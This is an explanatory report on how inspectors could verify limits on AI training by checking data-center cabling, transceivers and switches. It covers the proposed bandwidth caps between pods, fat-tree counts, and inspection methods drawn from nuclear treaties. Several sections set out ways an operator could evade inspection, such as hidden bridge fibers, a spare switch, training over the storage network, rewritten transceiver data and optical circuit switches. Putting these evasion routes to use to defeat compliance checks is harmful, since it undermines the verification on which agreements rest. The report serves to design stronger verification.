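# On-site inspection of data-center cabling, optical transceivers and switch inventories

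## What would inspectors be trying to establish, and why look at cables?

On-site inspection of data-center networks is a proposed way to check whether a state or company is keeping an agreement that limits AI development. Inspectors would enter a hall full of AI chips and count and trace the cables that connect the chips, the plug-in modules at the cables' ends and the switches between them. These agreements would let a data center run existing AI models for users but not train large new ones. They would do this by allowing chips to exchange data quickly within small groups but only very slowly between groups.

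*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. It argues that states may refuse to restrain their own AI work if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. Most ways of checking what a chip is doing involve information its owner wants to keep secret, but the network is less sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that an inspector who looks only at how the chips are connected does not need the algorithms, the data or the model.

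### Training and serving

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Scher and Thiergart's worked example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary.

Training sets a model's weights. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, predicts each next token, and computes a gradient for every weight, which is a small correction that would have improved the predictions. A large run spreads each step over thousands of chips. In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At the end of the step, the groups combine their gradients and all make the same correction, so the copies stay identical. Because there is one gradient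 per weight, each group sends out as many numbers as the model has weights, and receives as many back, every few seconds for weeks.

Serving, also called inference, does not change the weights. A user's request goes to one group of chips that holds a copy of the model, computes an answer and returns it. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) base their argument on this difference. They argue that one serving group's inputs and outputs don't depend on any other group, so serving would continue even if an inspector required the groups to be nearly cut off from one another.

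Traffic within a group of chips, which the literature calls a pod, is heavy in both training and serving, because a large model does not fit on one chip and the chips that share it constantly exchange intermediate results. Slowing these links would ruin serving as well, so the proposals restrict only the traffic that crosses the pod's boundary. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that serving one of the best models took at least about ten chips, and that efficiency kept improving up to perhaps 128, the pod size they adopt.

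### The equipment in the hall

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. A server is a box that typically holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall. Some recent designs make the whole rack almost a single machine. For example, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators over very fast links, mostly copper. These short, fast links inside a server or rack form the scale-up network.

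The scale-out network joins servers and racks into a cluster. Its cables plug into sockets, called ports, on the servers' network cards and on switches, the boxes that pass data from one port to another. Over more than a few meters the cable is usually optical fiber, a glass strand that carries light. Accelerators and switches work with electrical signals, so each end of a fiber needs an optical transceiver, a module about the size of a finger that slides into the port and converts between the two. Long runs often pass through a patch panel, a board of sockets where technicians can connect one fiber to another by hand. An ordinary patch panel has no electronics, so it does not appear in the device lists that network software compiles, and someone has to check it in person.

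Engineers measure network speeds in bits per second and data in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A common link speed in an AI cluster is 400 gigabits per second (400 Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes per second (50 GB/s).

### From locked chips to restricted networks

The idea of limiting the links between pods began as a feature of the chips themselves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit it to Kulp and colleagues, who introduced it as the "fixed set" in a 2024 working paper for RAND, the American research organization. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper's subtitle concerns technical features that could exempt chips from US export controls on advanced processors. The idea was therefore first proposed for trade policy, not for a treaty.

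*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set of accelerators would work. The manufacturer or integrator assembles the accelerators into a pod and authorizes each one in advance to connect only with the others in that pod. Links inside the pod run at full speed, while communication with anything outside is severely limited. A tamper-resistant hardware component attests to the arrangement, and the chips test themselves and shut down if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. The paper also describes a looser alternative, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of its neighbors, whose number is capped at a limit that a regulator can raise or lower.

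A fixed set could in principle enforce its own limits without on-site inspection. But this requires chips with the right security features, and hundreds of thousands of accelerators without them are already in use. O'Gara and colleagues also note that accelerators and network parts fail fairly often in large clusters, and a pod that blocks all outside hardware would also block replacements.

Scher and Thiergart proposed restricting the network around the chips instead of the chips themselves. In their version, the operator rearranges the hall's networking so that each pod has fast links inside and a very slow connection to everything else, which works with accelerators already in service. This requires regular, randomly timed inspections, cameras to detect rewiring between visits, and monitoring of the supply of the special networking equipment so that it arrives without hidden extra capacity.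 Scher and Thiergart concede that technicians can remove the arrangement as easily as they install it. They count this partly as a benefit, since the limits can change as training methods do, and partly as a weakness, since a state that decides to leave the agreement faces no technical obstacle.

### How far apart training and serving are

The scheme depends on training having to send much more data across a pod's boundary than serving does. Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B with pods of 128 H100 accelerators, the number Meta used for each copy of the model during most of its training.

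In training, each of the 405 billion gradients takes up 16 bits (two bytes), so a full set is about 810 GB. By their calculation, a step took about 6.2 seconds. In that time a pod has to send 810 GB and receive 810 GB, or about 131 GB/s in each direction. They chose the textbook pooling method that moves the least data, in which each pod sends its gradients once and receives the average once. Common methods move more, so this is a low estimate for ordinary data-parallel training.

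For serving, they wanted a high estimate. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. Meta reported that 16 accelerators could read about 5,000 input tokens per second. At that rate, 128 accelerators would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) at 17 bits per token. The same 16 accelerators write only about 1,000 tokens per second, which scales to 17 KB/s for 128 accelerators. A cross-check based on the text a pod consumed during training gave 45 KB/s.

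A rate of 131 GB/s is about 1.5 million times 85 KB/s, which is the reason to think a speed limit could separate the two activities.

Scher and Thiergart list several weaknesses in the estimate. The largest is the step from 16 accelerators to 128, because a bigger pod probably serves more tokens per accelerator as well as more in total. Newer figures support this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the exercise for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on a pod of 72 current accelerators. They assume up to 10,000 tokens per second for each accelerator, about thirty times the Llama figure, and two bytes per token, which gives 1.4 MB/s for the pod. Training traffic is on the order of 100 GB/s, so the gap shrinks to a factor of roughly 100,000. That still leaves plenty of room for a limit, but the gap narrows as hardware serves tokens faster and training methods exchange less data.

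### The proposed caps

Scher and Thiergart suggest, only as an illustration, a cap of 1 megabit per second (1 Mb/s) per pod in each direction. That is 125 KB/s, just above the 85 KB/s that serving needs. They compare it with a training run that sends 100 times less data per exchange than Llama's did and makes exchanges 100 times less often. Such a run would still need about 13 MB/s, so the cap would slow it roughly a hundredfold.

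With the cap at 125 KB/s, loading the Llama weights into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposed solution is equipment with a physical switch between a slow mode and an ordinary fast mode, say 400 Gb/s. The operator would be allowed to use the fast mode briefly at long intervals, such as every 48 hours, to load models.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes a cap a thousand times higher. It treats a rack of 72 accelerators as the pod and allows it 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. The brief assumes a much faster pod, one that reads up to 450,000 tokens per second. Plain text at that rate needs 5 to 6 MB/s, including internet protocol overhead, and a workload full of images could need 30 to 60 MB/s, so the cap is at least double what either would need. These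 figures deserve some caution because, by the company's own account, an AI system generated the appendix that contains them, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it.

Part of the thousandfold difference comes from newer hardware and from images. The rest comes from Lucid Computing's different aim, which is to stop only the training of models larger than the current frontier, since these would not fit in one pod's memory. A cap of 125 MB/s is almost ten times what Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth Llama-sized run would need, so on their assumptions it would not hold such a run back. Lucid Computing also adds a router that sends incoming requests to random pods, so that pods cannot easily pass work to one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 to 10 Mb/s, though their own estimate for a 72-accelerator pod, about 11 Mb/s in these units, is slightly above that range.

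Put in one unit, the quantities compare as follows.

| Traffic or link | Speed (Mb/s) |
|---|---|
| Tokens entering one serving pod (Llama 3.1 405B estimate) | 0.7 |
| Cap proposed in 2024 | 1 |
| Cap proposed in 2026 | 1,000 |
| One 400 Gb/s fiber link | 400,000 |
| Gradients leaving one training pod (Llama 3.1 405B estimate) | about 1,050,000 |

A single 400 Gb/s link is 400,000 times faster than the lower cap and 400 times faster than the higher one.

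### Why a cable cannot prove the cap

Inspectors cannot confirm a speed limit between pods by looking at the cables, because no ordinary cable in the hall is slow enough. Scher and Thiergart observe that standard Ethernet cables usually carry at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times their cap. Lucid Computing's looser cap of 1 Gb/s for a whole pod has the same problem, because servers commonly have a separate port for remote administration that runs at about that speed. A pod of 128 accelerators has sixteen servers, so these ports alone could carry about sixteen times the cap.

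Fiber is even less informative, because the same strand can serve a slow link or a very fast one, depending on the transceivers and ports at its ends. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the connection between a pod and the outside has to be fast some of the time so that the operator can load a model, so finding a 400 Gb/s transceiver there would not indicate a violation.

The cap therefore has to be enforced by a device on the pod's connection to the outside that lets data through no faster than the agreed rate. Scher and Thiergart imagine modified networking equipment with a visible switch position. Lucid Computing uses a traffic shaper, a standard network component that holds back data above a set rate, and suggests that two rival parties could each build one and install them in series, so that either device alone would enforce the limit. Inspectors can't confirm that a device keeps to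 its limit by counting cables. Engineers have to test it, and someone has to have guarded it on its way from the factory.

Inspectors can use the cabling to check whether data has another way out of the pod. A throttling device limits only the data that passes through it. Suppose the operator keeps a correctly working device on each pod's declared connection but also runs one undeclared 400 Gb/s fiber from a server in one pod to a server in the next. That fiber carries a full set of Llama gradients in about 16 seconds. Training steps that took 6.2 seconds would take several times longer, whereas each exchange over the declared connection would take 75 days, or nearly two hours under the looser cap.

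The extra route need not reach every accelerator either. O'Gara and colleagues note, in discussing chip-based limits, that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between clusters that are separate on paper, because the accelerators inside each pod can first combine their results over their own fast links. The same applies to cables. One such bridge joins two pods, and joining sixteen takes at least fifteen bridges, or one link from each pod to a hidden switch. An inspector is therefore looking for a small number of wrong connections in a very large network.

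### The claim a site would declare

For example, the operator of a hall with 2,048 accelerators in 16 pods of 128 would declare something like this: the hall holds these accelerators, in these pods; each pod has one outside connection, which runs through a throttling device set to the agreed cap; and no other path carries data out of any pod.

Cable inspection bears mainly on the last statement. It also helps with the first, since inspectors who trace the links inside a pod learn which accelerators belong to it. For the second, it shows only that the pod's declared connection runs through the device. Paths can also be wireless, and tracing fibers would not find those. Scher and Thiergart warn that a covert radio link at 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough to bring a pod into a distributed training run, and they suggest enclosing pods in metal screens that block radio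 signals.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a checking procedure in which the operator reports its own network traffic and must vouch that the reports have not been altered and that the monitoring covers every link between servers. In its weakest form, the second assurance is only the operator's word. Physical inspection would let an outsider test that claim.

Even a perfect test would cover only the halls that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues distinguish accounting for the use of known data centers from making sure nobody has hidden ones, and inspecting the cables in a declared hall helps only with the first. For declared halls, Scher and Thiergart rate their scheme as highly feasible and less than two years from readiness, and they call verification by inspection and cameras straightforward. They are less sure about showing that pods can communicate only through the throttled channel,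 a problem they expect to be solvable but do not solve. Lucid Computing lists cameras, enclosures, spot checks and an initial look inside every server, but leaves the full analysis of physical security for later.

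## How many cables, transceivers and switches should a hall contain?

To notice an extra cable, inspectors need to know how many to expect. The operator will declare a figure, and inspectors can compare it with their own estimate because most large AI clusters follow one of a few standard layouts. In these layouts, the numbers of accelerators and ports per switch largely determine how much other equipment the hall needs. But a hall contains several networks, and this calculation works well for only one of them.

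### The networks in an AI hall

Nvidia (2025) lists five networks in its standard design for clusters of GB200 racks: a scale-up network, a scale-out network, a storage network and two management networks, one of which also serves as the front end. Any of them could carry gradients between pods, so inspectors would have to look at all five.

In a GB200 rack, each accelerator has a scale-up link to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, and these links together carry 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. A 400 Gb/s fiber link carries 0.1 TB/s counted the same way. Inspectors would want to confirm that the scale-up network ends at the edge of the rack, since a scale-up connection between two pods would be faster than any single fiber link in the hall.

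Nvidia calls the scale-out network the compute fabric. In the GB200 design, each accelerator connects to it through its own 400 Gb/s network card. Most of the hall's cables belong to this network, which the pod rule is meant to cut.

Servers use the storage network to read training data and model weights, and to save copies of a model during training. In Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, a chapter of the design for its B300 servers, each eight-accelerator server needs more than 40 GB/s of storage traffic. A pod of 16 such servers, with 128 accelerators, could move 640 GB/s, almost five times the 131 GB/s that the gradients of Llama 3.1 405B required. An operator could therefore remove every scale-out cable between pods and still train over the storage network. Cisco (2026), in its leaner design for GB300 racks, reserves 12.5 Gb/s per accelerator for storage, or 200 GB/s for 128 accelerators, which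 is also more than the gradients required.

The front-end network carries user requests and software, and connects to the outside world. Nvidia calls it the in-band management network and builds it from 200 Gb/s connections. The out-of-band management network lets technicians restart and diagnose machines. It connects to every server, switch and power unit, mostly over slow copper cables.

These networks are nominally separate, but several of them share equipment. In the GB200 design, storage and front-end traffic run through the same physical switches, and the out-of-band cables connect to those switches too. Software keeps the traffic apart by labeling it, but inspectors cannot see the labels, and the operator can change them without touching a cable. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an assessment of devices that would copy data-center traffic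 for outside checking, notes that there is no standard AI data-center network and that some sites merge networks that others keep apart. Cankaya considers physical separation easier to verify, because the position of a wire is better evidence than a label on the data.

To comply with an interconnect limit, a hall would therefore have to go further than these designs. Each pod would need its own storage and management networks, or at least its own switches for them, and every connection out of the pod would have to pass through the throttling device.

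### How a fat tree works

The expected counts come from the scale-out network. A switch with *k* ports can connect *k* accelerators directly. To connect more, engineers add a second layer of switches, usually in an arrangement called a two-tier fat tree, which they build as follows.

Each leaf switch uses half its ports, *k*/2, for accelerators and the other half for cables up to the spine switches. Since as many cables go up as come down, the leaf can forward everything its accelerators send at full speed, and engineers call such a network non-blocking. At the largest size, each leaf has one cable to each spine switch, so there are *k*/2 spines. Each spine has *k* ports and so reaches *k* leaves. The totals are:

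- accelerators: *k* leaves × *k*/2 each = *k*²/2
- switches: *k* leaves + *k*/2 spines = 3*k*/2
- links: *k*²/2 from accelerators to leaves, and another *k*²/2 from leaves to spines

With 64-port switches, this gives 2,048 accelerators, 96 switches and 2,048 links between switches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, lists the same three numbers in its comparison of layouts. With 128-port switches, the maximum rises to 8,192 accelerators and 192 switches.

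A smaller cluster uses fewer switches and runs several parallel cables between each leaf and each spine. For *N* accelerators, it needs 2*N*/*k* leaves and *N*/*k* spines, rounded up, and 2*N* links. Beyond the two-tier maximum, engineers add a third layer. According to the formula in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026), each layer above the leaves adds one link and 2/*k* of a switch per accelerator, so a three-tier network has three links per accelerator instead of two.

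### Rail-optimized wiring

Most AI clusters use a modified fat tree. In a plain fat tree, all eight accelerators in a server would connect to the nearest leaf switch. In a rail-optimized layout, accelerator 1 of every server in a group connects to one leaf, accelerator 2 of every server to another, and so on. Engineers call each set of same-numbered accelerators a rail. *Rail-only* (2023) explains that this layout lets accelerators in the same position, which exchange the most data across servers in training, reach one another through a single switch. Traffic between different positions goes through the spines.

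Rail-optimized wiring changes where each cable goes but not how many cables there are, so the formulas still hold. It makes the cables longer, because a server's eight cables now run to eight switches, some in distant racks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, lists this as a drawback, since the longer runs need optical transceivers, which are expensive and use a lot of power.

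### The example hall, wired two ways

The hall with 2,048 accelerators has 256 servers, each with eight accelerators. We assume that each accelerator has one 400 Gb/s link, every switch has 128 ports, every link is optical, and each end of a link has its own transceiver.

If the operator wires the hall as one training cluster, each leaf takes 64 accelerators, so the hall needs 32 leaves. Another 2,048 cables run from the leaves to 16 spines and fill the spines' ports, with four cables between each leaf and each spine. The hall then has 48 switches, 4,096 links and 8,192 transceiver ends in total.

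If the operator wires the hall as 16 isolated pods of 128, one 128-port switch connects each pod without any spines. The hall then needs 16 switches, 2,048 links and 4,096 link ends. Each switch is full, so a pod's slow connection to the outside has to go through the servers' other network cards.

The last two assumptions do not hold in real halls. Cisco's switches have 64 sockets each, and each socket takes one 800 Gb/s module that provides two 400 Gb/s ports, so there are fewer modules than ports. With modules like these in the switches and single-port modules in the servers, the training cluster needs 5,120 modules (2,048 in servers and 3,072 in switches), and the isolated pods need 3,072 (2,048 in servers and 1,024 in switches).

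Copper cables change the counts more. They come with connectors attached and need no optical transceivers, but Cankaya puts the practical reach of fast copper cables at about three to five meters. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for B300 servers puts four servers in each rack, so a pod of 16 servers would occupy four neighboring racks, and copper might reach the pod's switch from all of them. In that case the isolated pods would need no optical transceivers for their fast network.

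| Equipment in the scale-out network | One training cluster | 16 isolated pods |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 48 | 16 |
| Links from accelerators to switches | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Links between switches | 2,048 | 0 |
| Transceiver ends, all links optical | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Transceiver modules, two-port modules in switches | 5,120 | 3,072 |
| Transceiver ends, copper to the accelerators | 4,096 | 0 |

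Both columns contain the figure 4,096 ends. It fits isolated pods with optical links throughout, and also a training cluster that uses copper to the servers and fiber between the switches. A transceiver count is of little use unless inspectors also record which ports the transceivers occupy.

### Why a matching count is not enough

An operator can train across pods without the full network in the left-hand column. That network is non-blocking, meaning any accelerator can send data to any other at full speed, which training does not require. *RailX* (2025) gives the example of a fat tree with 64-port switches and a third of the usual capacity between its halves, which connects 3,072 accelerators instead of 2,048 at a lower cost.

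A cheater could go much further. On Scher and Thiergart's low estimate, each pod in a Llama-type data-parallel run has to send about 1.05 Tb/s, slightly less than three 400 Gb/s links can carry. Common ways of pooling gradients move up to twice as much data, which would take six links. Sixteen pods with three to six links each would need only 48 to 96 extra links, which would fit on one extra switch. The hall would then have 17 switches instead of 16 and 2 to 5 percent more cables than it declared. An inspector could mistake that difference for an ordinary counting error, though a full training network would be hard to overlook.

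An operator can also build a larger cluster without extra equipment. *Rail-only* argues that training large language models does not need the spine layer, because traffic between accelerators in different positions can first cross from one accelerator to another inside a server. In the example hall, an operator could take 128 servers and connect accelerator 1 of each to one switch, accelerator 2 of each to a second switch, and so on up to the eighth. The operator would then wire the other 128 servers the same way to eight more switches. This takes 16 switches, 2,048 links and 4,096 transceiver ends, the same as the isolated pods, but the hall now has two groups of 1,024 accelerators instead of 16 groups of 128.

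DeepSeek's results suggest that this kind of wiring reduces performance very little. Its engineers built a cluster of just over 2,000 accelerators with eight separate networks, one for each position in the server, and no cables or switches between them. Unlike in the rail-only proposal, each network had its own spines. When they trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 accelerators, the cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens per day, compared with 272.52 billion when they rewired it as a single network. So an inspector who finds several networks with no cables or switches between them may have found a single pod, since the servers themselves may join the networks.

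In a compliant version of the example hall, all eight cables from a server lead to the same switch, while in the rail-only version they lead to eight different switches. Inspectors could see the difference by following the cables of a few servers, but not from total counts of cables, transceivers or switches.

### Comparison with published designs

Nvidia and Cisco publish detailed designs for training clusters that can be used to check the left-hand column of the table. The closest in size is part of the April design in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for its Rubin NVL8 servers (Nvidia 2026). (SuperPOD is Nvidia's name for a standard large cluster and is unrelated to pods in the sense of an interconnect limit.) For 2,304 accelerators, the design has 32 leaves, 18 spines, 2,304 cables from servers to leaves and 2,304 from leaves to spines.

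The cable numbers match the formula exactly. Each leaf switch serves 72 accelerators and has 72 cables going up, so it uses 144 ports. With *k* = 144, the formula gives 32 leaves and 16 spines, two fewer spines than Nvidia lists. Nvidia probably uses 18 spines because each leaf's 72 upward cables divide evenly among 18 but not among 16. This leaves 288 spine ports spare.

The ratio of transceivers to accelerators matches as well. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists the parts for a cluster of 4,608 accelerators, including 4,608 modules in the servers and 4,608 two-port modules for the links between switches. The leaves also need two-port modules on the server side, which by calculation should number 2,304. The total is 2.5 modules per accelerator, the same as in the example hall (5,120 for 2,048).

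The printed list, however, gives 2,034 instead of 2,304, almost certainly because someone swapped two digits. An inspector who used the printed number as a baseline would wrongly conclude that a compliant hall had 270 extra modules. Nvidia says the list is only representative and that customers must finalize it for their own design.

In the same list, storage and in-band management, which lie outside the scale-out network, account for 2,861 of the 12,077 itemized cables (nearly a quarter) and 40 of the 140 switches. At the same proportion, the example hall would have roughly 1,300 more cables than the table shows. The number of these extra cables depends on how much storage the operator wants, so no simple formula predicts it.

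Designs for the same number of accelerators can differ greatly in their number of switches. For 1,152 accelerators the published counts are as follows.

| Design | Speed per accelerator | Switches in the scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Rubin NVL8 servers | 800 Gb/s | 24 (16 leaf, 8 spine) |
| Cisco, GB300 racks, one network | 400 Gb/s | 41 (32 leaf, 9 spine) |
| Cisco, GB300 racks, two parallel networks | 800 Gb/s | 82 (64 leaf, 18 spine) |
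| Nvidia, GB200 racks | 400 Gb/s | 130 (64 leaf, 48 spine, 18 in a third layer) |

The range comes partly from the size of the switches, partly from the third layer in the GB200 design, which allows much larger clusters, and partly from ports that the designers leave empty. In Cisco's single-network design, each leaf switch connects to 36 accelerators, one rail of two racks, and has 36 cables going up to the next layer, so it uses 72 of its 128 ports. Cisco has 32 leaves where the formula gives 18, and about 1,800 leaf ports are empty.

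The number of cables follows the formula much more closely than the number of switches does. Cisco's single network has 1,152 cables to the accelerators and 1,152 between switches, a total of two per accelerator, as in Nvidia's Rubin design. The version with two parallel networks has exactly twice as many. An inspector who knows the number of accelerators, layers and parallel networks can predict the number of cables well, but the number of switches depends on the operator's choices.

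Two existing clusters also resemble the standard layouts. *SAKURAONE* (2025) describes a rail-optimized cluster in Japan with 16 leaves and 8 spines, the two-to-one ratio the formula predicts. According to the 2024 survey, Alibaba uses a two-tier design with two parallel networks, like Cisco's larger version. All of these are training clusters, so they confirm only the left-hand column of the example. The right-hand column still rests on arithmetic.

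### What weakens the fixed ratios

Ordinary planning explains some of the differences between an honest hall and the formula. Nvidia builds its clusters in units of 72 servers. Its *Network Fabrics* chapter for the Rubin servers advises customers who buy fewer to install the switches and leaf-to-spine cables for the full unit and leave part of the network unused. The example hall's 256 servers come to about three and a half units, so under this advice it would have the network for four, with 50 switches instead of 48 and 256 more cables between switches than the formula gives. An inspector could not treat this surplus as a sign of cheating, but someone could easily attach an undeclared link to an unused port or cable.

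The number of ports on a switch increasingly depends on how it is configured. According to *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026), a current 102.4 Tb/s switch can run 64 ports at 1.6 Tb/s, 128 at 800 Gb/s, 256 at 400 Gb/s or 512 at 200 Gb/s. Eight 256-port switches with rail-only wiring would connect all 2,048 accelerators in the example hall.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft already use this flexibility in their largest training clusters. Their design splits each accelerator's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a separate parallel network of 512-port switches. Two layers of switches can then connect 131,072 accelerators, with two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network.

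A 512-port switch has room for four pods of 128, separated only by its settings, so an agreement would have to require that no switch serve more than one pod. A cable may also no longer correspond to one link. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes passive "shuffle boxes" that regroup the fibers from many cables so that each network card reaches every parallel network with less cabling. Inspectors and operators would have to agree beforehand whether to count cables, fibers or links.

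Rack-scale systems partly help inspectors. The accelerators in a GB200 rack connect through cable cartridges built into the back, which inspectors cannot easily trace by eye. But if the agreement treats the rack as the pod, the pod needs no scale-out switches or transceivers. A hall with 28 such racks (2,016 accelerators) should then have none of either, and any fast cable between racks would need an explanation. However, existing racks come with scale-out network cards already installed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports eight cards for every four accelerators in Nvidia's latest racks, twice as many per accelerator as in the GB200 design.

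Some new switches have no separate transceivers to count. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch has its optics built in next to the switch chip (co-packaged optics), and fibers connect directly to the switch. If the example hall used such switches, its only separate transceivers would be the 2,048 in the servers' network cards, whether it was one training cluster or 16 isolated pods. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart from the fibers and switches alone. The change is not universal, since Nvidia's April 2026 parts list for Rubin servers still includes thousands of separate transceivers.

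Optical circuit switches are the most serious difficulty. They redirect light from one fiber to another without converting it into an electrical signal, so they contain no transceivers. They can also change which fibers connect to which on command. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a cluster in which a top layer of these switches joins large blocks of servers, and compares it to clusters that Google has already deployed. In such a hall, inspectors could trace every fiber correctly and find no path between two pods, and the operator could create one moments after they left without moving a cable. The safe assumption is that any two fibers entering the same optical circuit switch may be connected. Isolated pods don't need these switches on their fast networks, so an agreement could ban them there.

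## What can inspectors count, read and trace on site?

Sixteen isolated pods and two groups of 1,024 accelerators can contain the same switches, cables and transceivers, so inspectors have to find out where the cables go. They can physically trace the cables, which is slow. They can also read each switch's list of the devices directly connected to it, which takes minutes, but the operator controls the software that produces those lists. Inspectors therefore need both methods, and they need to know whose equipment produced each reading.

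*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a typical inspection arrangement, used for example under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. The host country escorted the inspectors throughout the visit, provided some of their equipment and checked what they brought with them. The inspectors could then test the equipment against calibration standards to check for sabotage. Inspectors in a data center would probably work under similar conditions.

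### The operator's declaration

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors under existing treaties tour the site, draw up a detailed plan, carry out the physical inspection and then review the facility's records. In a data center, inspectors would want some of the records before the tour, so that they have a list to check the hall against.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One tool is the physical inventory listing, for which a nuclear facility counts and measures all its nuclear material and reports the type, quantity, form and exact location, along with any changes since the last report. Krawec's AI version is a confidential list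 of all the hardware in a data center, including the networking hardware. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

For cable inspection, the list would also need to include connections. The operator of the example hall would declare each server, switch and patch panel with its serial number and position, and the port at either end of each cable. The fast network alone would take 2,048 lines in the list. The operator would also declare the storage, front-end and management cables, the spare parts and the floor plans.

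Most of these records should already exist. Nvidia's certification exam for the technicians who install AI racks covers inventory checks, photographs of the finished cabling and as-built diagrams, which show the cabling as installed rather than as planned. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes a cluster whose engineers used software to generate the list of intended port-to-port connections.

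A detailed declaration is useful even if it is false, because it is easier to disprove. The 2023 study of nuclear arms control gives the example of a country that declares how many missiles it has at each base. Inspectors can disprove that declaration by visiting a single base, but they would need to know about many bases to disprove a national total. Similarly, one cable that runs to the wrong switch contradicts a port-by-port list, though the total number of cables might still be correct.

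### The building

The IAEA checks buildings through design information verification. Countries must submit design information for their nuclear facilities, such as floor plans. During and after construction, inspectors compare it with what they see, measure rooms with simple tools, study satellite images, and sometimes use equipment that can detect changes to a room or underground rooms nearby. According to the 2023 study, these checks are meant to ensure that the design does not make violations easy to hide and to let the agency plan later inspections from accurate drawings.

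Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks to confirm that AI data centers have no hidden rooms containing undeclared accelerators. They list these checks among 15 supplementary measures, which they consider either too limited to verify compliance alone or clearly possible to evade.

An interconnect limit makes the search harder, because the hidden equipment can be much smaller than a cluster. One extra switch could join all 16 pods in the example hall, and a switch fits in a cabinet or above a ceiling panel. Inspectors would need to look under raised floors, above ceilings and in electrical rooms, and to compare the building's outer dimensions with those of the rooms inside. A hidden switch also gives off heat and needs power, so inspectors can follow the power cables.

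Inspectors can use their own tape measures, laser distance meters and satellite images, but the drawings come from the operator. Many halls that an agreement would cover already exist, so inspectors could not watch contractors put up the walls or lay things under the floor.

### Switch rooms, racks and ports

Inspectors need no instruments for the first pass through the switch rooms and rows of racks. They can count servers and switches, read model and serial numbers from the labels, and see which ports contain a transceiver, which transceivers have a cable and which port lights are on. They need the operator to unlock cabinets and, if the agreement allows them to look inside servers, to shut the servers down and open them.

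In the isolated-pod version of the hall, inspectors should find every socket on the 16 switches filled and eight modules in the fast ports of each server. They also have to check the servers' storage, front-end and management ports.

Inspectors also have to count empty ports, because a technician can turn one into a working link within minutes by adding a transceiver and a fiber. Empty ports are not suspicious in themselves, since honest operators leave many of them. If inspectors record where they are, the next team can see whether the operator has since filled any. The IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material and checks them on later visits. An agreement could provide for similar seals on unused ports.

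Spare transceivers in a storeroom matter for the same reason. The 48 to 96 extra links that could join 16 pods for training would need at most 192 modules, which would fit in a drawer.

Unlit fiber, which is installed but carries no signal, is the hardest of these items to see and has an innocent explanation. Nvidia's cabling guidelines recommend installing spare cables in advance to replace any that fail. Nvidia also says that cables for InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, rarely fail, and suggests planning for one spare per 200 end points. For the 2,048 fast links in the example hall, that is about 10 spares if only the accelerators count as end points, or about 20 if both ends of every link do. This advice would not explain 50 unlit fibers running between pods.

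### Identity data in transceivers

Each transceiver contains a small memory chip that stores the manufacturer's name, part number, serial number, date of manufacture and type of link supported. The manufacturer loads this data. Fast copper cables have the same kind of chip in their connectors. Many transceivers also measure their own temperature and the strength of the light they send and receive.

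A switch reads this data when a technician plugs in the module, so the operator can export a list for the whole hall in minutes without disturbing traffic. Inspectors would use the list to find modules that the declaration omits or that are faster than the port is supposed to be. Light levels help with tracing. If a module receives much less light than the module at the far end sends, the fiber may be dirty or damaged, or it may pass through equipment that is not in the drawings.

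The operator's switch produces all of these readings. To get an independent reading, inspectors can have a technician remove a module and plug it into the inspectors' handheld reader, which interrupts the link. They can also compare the module's memory with the serial number printed on its case. But even the inspectors' reader shows only what was written to the memory, which can usually be rewritten. Companies that sell compatible modules routinely rewrite it so that other brands' switches will accept them. The identity data is therefore most useful for finding duplicates and gaps, and is weak proof that a particular module is genuine.

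### Following a fiber

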